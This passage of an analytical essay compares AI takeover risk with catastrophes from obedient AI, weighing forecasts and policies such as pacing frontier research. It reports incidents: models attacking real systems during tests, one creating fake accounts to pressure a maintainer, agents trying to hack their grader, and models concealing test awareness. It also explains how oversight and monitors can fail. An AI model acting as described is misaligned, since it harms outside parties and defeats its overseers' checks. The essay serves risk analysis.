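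The Stockfish example also counts against MIRI, since Stockfish pursues a win only within a game of chess and has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program. In this it resembles the superhuman but bounded services that Drexler described. MIRI can fairly reply that companies are now building agents for open-ended work, which has no such bounds. Because nobody can yet verify a model's goals, MIRI has good grounds for saying we don't know whether they are safe, but this doesn't show that they are very probably lethal.

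MIRI's 90% estimate also applies only if someone builds superintelligence and governments fail to respond. If the chance of both within ten years is 30%, the risk is 27%, which is still far more than any plausible value of q × t.

A critic raised a similar objection in an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, writing that takeover "trumps all the others" on the paper's list of challenges because the others mostly assume that people stay in control. Moorhouse replied that a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin every other preparation, yet nobody spends the whole wedding budget on car safety. The critic thought this made takeover sound far too unlikely, and suggested instead a wedding where one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half of the engineers on the guest list consider a death trap.

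Moorhouse also compared a person who puts the risk of takeover at 60% with one who puts it at 1%. If work on each danger is equally tractable and neglected, the first person should value work on takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. But the first should value other work about 0.4 times as highly as the second does (40/99), because the first sees a 40% chance that it will matter and the second sees a 99% chance. At the critic's estimate of about 90% for takeover, that ratio falls to 0.1. The critic added that if the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, there is no point in preparing for a world that has it.

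Moorhouse's reply is a good argument about how to divide effort, but it doesn't show that takeover is the smaller risk. A better answer to the objection is that takeover makes moot only the problems that come after it. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are already here. A war over new weapons could also come first, and might delay superintelligence by destroying chip factories.

### Christiano's warning

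Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models from people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

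In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano said the risk of AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Together these figures suggest he thinks a superintelligence built that soon would take over at least 30% of the time. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. The evidence he cited included the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

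If Christiano is right, the claim fails. For it to hold, even if q were 1, automated research would need more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and about a 50% chance within three years if companies went at full speed. His views deserve a lot of weight because he has worked on alignment for years and was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. But the 10% figure is one person's judgement, and the mathematics and the faster pace of AI research mainly show that a superintelligence could arrive soon, not that it would want to take over.

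Christiano is also one of the few people who have estimated the probability of both dangers. In 2023 he gave takeover a 22% chance. He gave a further 9% to most people dying for other reasons, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, during the rapid change around powerful AI, and another 15% to humanity ruining its future in some other way during that period, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. The last two add up to 24%, so he saw the two dangers as about equally likely.

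### How loose the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the best-known recent attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophes, uses four leading AI models as forecasters. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard takes the median and updates every week.

The main event forecast by AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The first results, from 10 September, put its probability at 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the 2050 figure as under 5%, perhaps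 because the institute's dashboard had updated. When each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it expected, its forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel of people similar questions in May and June. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress was riskier because policy and society would have less time to adapt, which is the basic argument for transition risk.

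However, these forecasts don't separate the two dangers. The headline event includes both a takeover that kills a billion people and a terrorist attack that kills as many with the help of an obedient AI assistant. It leaves out a takeover that kills fewer than 10% of people. It might also leave out a nuclear war that started because AI had helped one country build better missile defences, since AI might not count as the proximate cause.

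The comparison also shouldn't combine the dashboard's low takeover risk with a value of t from another source. Someone who accepts that AI has only a 0.47% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 should also expect very few obedient systems to help cause such a disaster by then, so both sides of the comparison are tiny on the dashboard's numbers.

There are good reasons to doubt those numbers. The institute points out that AI now forecasts about as accurately as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and might suddenly change course, such as the size of a simulated epidemic. AI risk could easily behave like that. The four models were also trained on much of the same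 text, so their median contains less information than the median of four independent experts.

Definitions make an even bigger difference. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra precautions. These estimates are far higher than 0.47% partly because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. They are also averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up, whereas the institute reports medians.

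The institute's panel also gives high probabilities when the threshold for harm is low. The median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, they put the chance that it would come by 2031 at one in four, which implies a roughly 15% chance of one by then.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
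| Christiano, speaking to Patel | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| AIRO's models | AI kills at least 10% of people | One year | 0.01% |
| AIRO's models | AI kills at least 10% of people | To the end of 2030 | 0.47% |
| Panel experts | AI kills at least 10% of people | To 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Harford | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
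| MIT's experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Panel experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% |

Christiano's figure for the next year is a thousand times the dashboard's, partly because people might survive a takeover. But even if only one takeover in ten killed a tenth of humanity, his figure would imply a 1% chance of such a disaster, a hundred times the models' estimate. The risk from a misaligned agent is too uncertain for any value of q or t to settle which risk is larger.

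Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is a useful way to talk about AI. Forecasters usually improve by making precise predictions and checking the results, but nobody would be alive to check a prediction of extinction that came true. Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller losses, because people can score them and the results might provide evidence about larger losses.

### Severity, timing and attention

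Comparing probabilities alone understates the danger of takeover, which by definition people can't reverse. A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would be the deadliest event in history, with more than 800 million deaths, but the survivors could rebuild. If you consider takeover ten times as bad as the typical transition catastrophe, q × t has to be ten times the probability of takeover for the two dangers to matter equally. In the first example, where q × t is 3%, the transition would be the larger danger only if the probability of takeover were below 0.3%.

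Some transition disasters would be permanent too. A new technology might kill everyone, or a dictator with a loyal robot army might never lose power. And someone who cares mostly about people alive today may not see takeover as much worse. In his 2023 estimates, Christiano gave an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover, compared with 9% for other causes.

Transition disasters could happen earlier than an AI takeover, because they only require AI that is very good at one thing, such as finding flaws in software. To take over, AI would probably have to be good at hacking, strategy and persuasion, and able to keep its own computers running without people. Smaller disasters also give some warning, and several of the institute's forecasters expected them to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed 10% of the population. A misaligned AI planning a takeover would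 have a reason to hide its plans, so governments might get no such warning.

It is harder to compare how much attention each risk gets. Harford worries that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. MacAskill and Moorhouse spend little of their paper on takeover because others have already discussed it at length. But transition risk isn't neglected everywhere. Governments have worked on biological weapons and arms control for decades, and the five risks that MIT's experts rated most severe include competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. Neglect also doesn't make a danger larger, though one more person working on a neglected danger might achieve more.

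### Agents that attacked real systems

There is now some direct evidence of how misaligned agents behave. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

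The testers' mistake made the attacks possible, but Anthropic didn't treat it as a full excuse. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is more worrying. In July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, and the institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

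*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So the model didn't attack only because it mistakenly believed the target was fake, and teaching a model what is harmful may not be enough to stop it from doing harm.

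Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Lermen cites evidence that models notice tests more often than they say so. During testing of Mythos Preview, researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs of test awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When the researchers suppressed this awareness, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

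These agents were trying to complete tasks that people had given them, not to take over anything, and they treated rules and other people's property as obstacles. This behavior is a small-scale version of what MIRI describes, so it makes the argument about obstacles more credible. It provides much less evidence about whether agents will develop lasting goals of their own.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would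 detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on evidence left out of the public version.

This is reassuring about the risk in July 2026, but the outlook for 2027 is rather alarming. If models are safe mostly because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, the risk will grow as they improve, and Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

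### When the researchers are agents

The risks from automated research and misaligned agents overlap, because agents do the automated research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives the automation of AI research as the first reason loss of control could come very soon. Lermen cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named this kind of automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

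How large each danger looks therefore depends partly on whether risks are grouped by outcome or by cause. Suppose automated AI research raises the risk of takeover from 1% to 6%, while the automation of other sciences adds a 2% risk of catastrophe by other routes. Takeover is the larger danger if we group by outcome, at 6% to 2%. But if we group by cause, automated research accounts for seven of the eight percentage points, five from takeover and two from other catastrophes. The definition of transition risk used here groups by outcome, because it excludes harm that depends on AI disobeying people. A government deciding how fast to let AI companies automate their research should care more about the grouping by cause.

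Lermen gives three reasons to expect automated AI research to make misalignment more likely. One is that each advance would speed up the next, so people would have less time to study each generation of AI before it was replaced. Another is that AI agents would produce far more text than people could read. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens a second, together they would produce almost a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about a hundred million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's AI computing power, the share would fall to about a millionth within four years.

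Reviewers could check a random sample of the agents' actions instead of reading everything. If they checked one in 10,000, they would have a 95% chance of catching a type of misbehaviour that occurred 30,000 times, but they would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage. Companies can use other AI models to read the rest and flag anything suspicious, but this helps only if those models are reliable. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking a system once it has been right a few times. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also stop working if companies adopt models that reason without words.

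Lermen's other reason is that work on AI's capabilities is easier to automate than work on alignment. A coding benchmark gives a clear score, and a model can't fake a program that runs. No comparable score exists for honesty or willingness to accept correction, and a model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test. Automation might therefore increase AI's power much faster than its safety. If this produced a strongly superhuman system that resisted correction, its developers might be unable to retrain it, pause it or go back to an earlier version.

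Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could produce safety assessments that are convincing and badly wrong. This could happen even if the agents doing the research were well-meaning. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, focuses on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe is one such task.

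They expect such errors to be worse when AI does the work. Training that rewards agents for satisfying human reviewers tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes may not look like human ones, and some of the arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate. Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If five independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of missing a flaw, all five would miss it only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If the reviewers were five copies that think exactly alike, they would all miss it 20% of the time.

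These arguments are about future systems, and human alignment researchers make mistakes too. But the scenario is hard to classify as either a transition risk or a misaligned-agent risk, because it involves both. Obedient agents would make honest errors, people would rely on their work, and the company would release a misaligned successor that nobody intended to build.

Experiments have already shown that teams of present-day AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why this happens on software and consulting tasks, and traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which is familiar from human organisations. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as the safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent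 publish a safety specification. Any automated laboratory could easily adopt either measure, though a safety lead built from the same model as the other agents may miss the same problems.

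## What could change the order or reduce the danger?

Building defences early and restricting access to dangerous abilities would mainly lower the risk from the transition. Automating safety research and slowing AI R&D would mainly lower the risk from misaligned agents. Slowing AI R&D would also do the most to change the order, because it would delay superintelligence while the rest of science continued.

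### Building defences before the dangers arrive

Bostrom proposed differential technology development in 2002. He doubted that bans could stop a commercially valuable technology, but thought people could influence which technologies came first. In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) compare this approach to climate policy, which brings forward low-emission technologies. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), says the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, and finds that both are sometimes possible.

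Early detection of new pathogens is a good example. Laboratories often test for a list of known threats, so they could miss an engineered virus that isn't on it. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to expand such a system and cut the time it takes from fourteen days to three. If an outbreak doubled every four days, raising the alarm eleven days sooner would let people respond when about a seventh as many were infected.

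Governments are paying for defences too. The UK plans a laboratory that will use AI to develop medical countermeasures, with £100 million from the state and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* (2026). The lab will also work on detecting threats, according to Moon's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

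These sums may not be enough. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers sooner than defenders, because AI models can improve much faster than anyone can build physical defences. That is a reason to start on the physical defences first.

The main objection is that it can be hard to tell in advance which technologies are defensive. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples. A missile shield protects a country but also makes a first strike more tempting. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or might give companies and governments a new way to control people. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to their own side. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology,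 but few people who worry about these risks would include it today.

Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) quotes a more sweeping version of this objection from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. But some are much easier to separate than others. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, and it is hard to see how an attacker would gain much from an early-warning system. The objection is strongest for general abilities, such as better modeling of how viruses infect cells. Nielsen suggests that independent evaluators keep reassessing which projects count as defensive.

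Most of these defences would also help against a misaligned agent, which might use the same pathogens or software flaws as a terrorist. The approach could backfire if people used it to justify building more powerful AI sooner.

### Automating safety research early

If AI speeds up AI research, it matters a great deal which research it speeds up first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. If that gap lasted two years, those areas would make 20 years of progress at today's pace, while safety research would make two.

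The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. Its author scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can tell whether they are making progress, how much the work depends on new insights, and whether extra labour is useful without extra chips. They then averaged these scores with ratings from three AI models and weighted the factors by importance. A higher total means AI should speed up the area sooner.

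| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 |
| AI control (containing models that may be misaligned) | 5.78 |
| Better algorithms for initial training | 5.37 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 |
| Average of all five capabilities areas | 6.45 |
| Average of all five safety areas | 5.21 |

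Capabilities research gains most from clear measures of success. Safety research's one big advantage is that it depends less on scarce chips. The author gave these two factors equal weight and warns that the result is sensitive to the weights, but the averages are fairly robust to changing one weight at a time. The weight on chips would have to more than double, from 2.5 to about 5.4, before safety research came out ahead.

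The scores are a bigger weakness, since they come from about a week's work and from AI models that may share the author's assumptions. The method also can't convert a score into a date. A gap of 1.24 points could mean three months or five years, and a sudden improvement in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that results in other sciences are hard to check too. Nobody can train a model by waiting to see whether its idea cures Alzheimer's disease, and neuroscience has plenty of data but not enough theory. Even in capabilities research, a higher benchmark score may not mean that a model is more useful. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to build systems with good research judgement, and the methods that work in other fields might also work for safety.

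This is a good reason to expect some help with safety research. But a bad method for aligning a superintelligence might fail only once the superintelligence exists, whereas a bad drug usually fails in a trial. The post acknowledges that this last step is harder to verify in AI safety than elsewhere, and its author is still "pretty worried".

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents researched whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two people reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, Anthropic says the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, and people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring. So agents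 can already do excellent safety research when someone gives them a way to score the results, but the score may not measure what matters.

The forecast's main recommendation is that safety researchers start building tools to automate their own work, because doing so would show them which problems remain. It also recommends turning more safety questions into measurable ones, for instance by deliberately training models to misbehave and testing which methods detect it. It suggests that companies reserve some of their computing for safety research, and let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. OpenAI says one reason to automate its research is to help with alignment, but that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

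Better safety research would do little to stop people from misusing obedient AI. It could increase transition risk if it made companies confident enough to release powerful research systems sooner. Tools that automate safety research may also automate capabilities research, although the forecast predicts that safety will gain more. AI can also produce safety assessments that are convincing but wrong.

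### Slowing AI research while other uses continue

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. A meaningful pause would need several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on when the pause would start and end and who would settle disputes.

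Verification is the hardest part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic notes that arms-control treaties show verification is possible, but that the inspections and trust behind them took decades to build.

Some critics of the proposal questioned Anthropic's motives. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, who complained that the company warned of disaster and then raced ahead. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, thought Anthropic was thinking of its expected stock-market listing and didn't plan to take the option it was discussing. The June statement committed Anthropic to little, since the company promised to slow down only if its rivals did.

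Support soon spread to other companies. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did ask for that in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but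 more capable swarm could take over huge numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal help from governments.
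3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because models are now capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

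In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. The purpose of outside evaluators is to check what companies say, so the case for them doesn't depend on trusting Amodei.

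Restricting a single model can fail to slow research, as happened at OpenAI in August. When the company restricted its Astra model, most of the computing power this freed went to other models. Judging by OpenAI's figures, the total computing power used for the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by only about 2%. The restriction may have made the research safer, but slowing it would require limiting all of a company's research computing.

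AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes such a limit. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. They would have to publish the safety research, so a company that secretly worked on capabilities would be helping its competitors.

Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which is a rough guide here, cutting research computing to a tenth without reducing labour would slow progress to about 35% of its previous rate (0.1^0.45). AI researchers run on the same chips, so if their labour also fell to a tenth, the rate would fall to 10%.

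The group admits that companies could get around the limits, for example by training on data from their customers' use. Most of the extra time from a fixed percentage would also come early on, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety research. One alternative is to bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI R&D. Another is to have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe and set a maximum. That would target the danger directly, but a government could abuse it to punish a company it disliked.

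These limits would give people more time to work on alignment, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce transition risk. Chips that companies can't use for AI research could go to biologists, chemists and weapons designers instead. Science might then speed up in the short term, making it more likely that AI automates most research before superintelligence arrives. Slower AI development would still help if governments used the time to build defences.

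### Restricting dangerous research abilities

AI companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a biologist developing a vaccine may ask much the same questions as someone developing a weapon. One solution is to give stronger tools only to people the company has checked. OpenAI does this with Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted developers working on defences against biological threats.

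Checking users is difficult too. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people hid their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic's monitoring caught those five, but nobody knows how many it missed.

The US government has tried a much blunter restriction. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. Access returned on 1 July. A rule based on nationality would block a British vaccine researcher but wouldn't prevent an American terrorist from using the models.

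Companies that sell synthetic DNA may also be able to stop an attack by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. But the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that US rules improve screening only for federally funded research and don't bind every private provider. It recommends checking customers, reporting suspicious orders, and detecting people who split a dangerous sequence into several harmless-looking orders.

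Voluntary screening is weak because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. If each of 20 suppliers independently had a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous order, someone who tried them all would have an 88% chance of getting it (1 − 0.9²⁰). Suppliers could prevent this by sharing information about rejected orders.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening of DNA orders compulsory. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, bars individuals from buying biological agents and equipment on a control list and requires organisations to register such purchases, but this is not the same as screening every DNA order.

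Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the biggest gap in restrictions on AI itself. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't check users, monitor their requests or withdraw the model, and users can remove the model's refusals with further training. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models also apply to open-weight ones, but regulators can't recall downloaded copies. If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability a year after closed ones, refusals and user vetting on closed models delay the spread of that ability by about a year. Banning open-weight models would extend the delay, but it would also keep useful tools from many scientists and leave more power with a few companies and governments.

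DNA screening would still work after that year, and it would also hinder a misaligned agent that needed to order biological materials. Software attacks have no equivalent checkpoint, so restrictions there can do little more than give defenders time to fix flaws.
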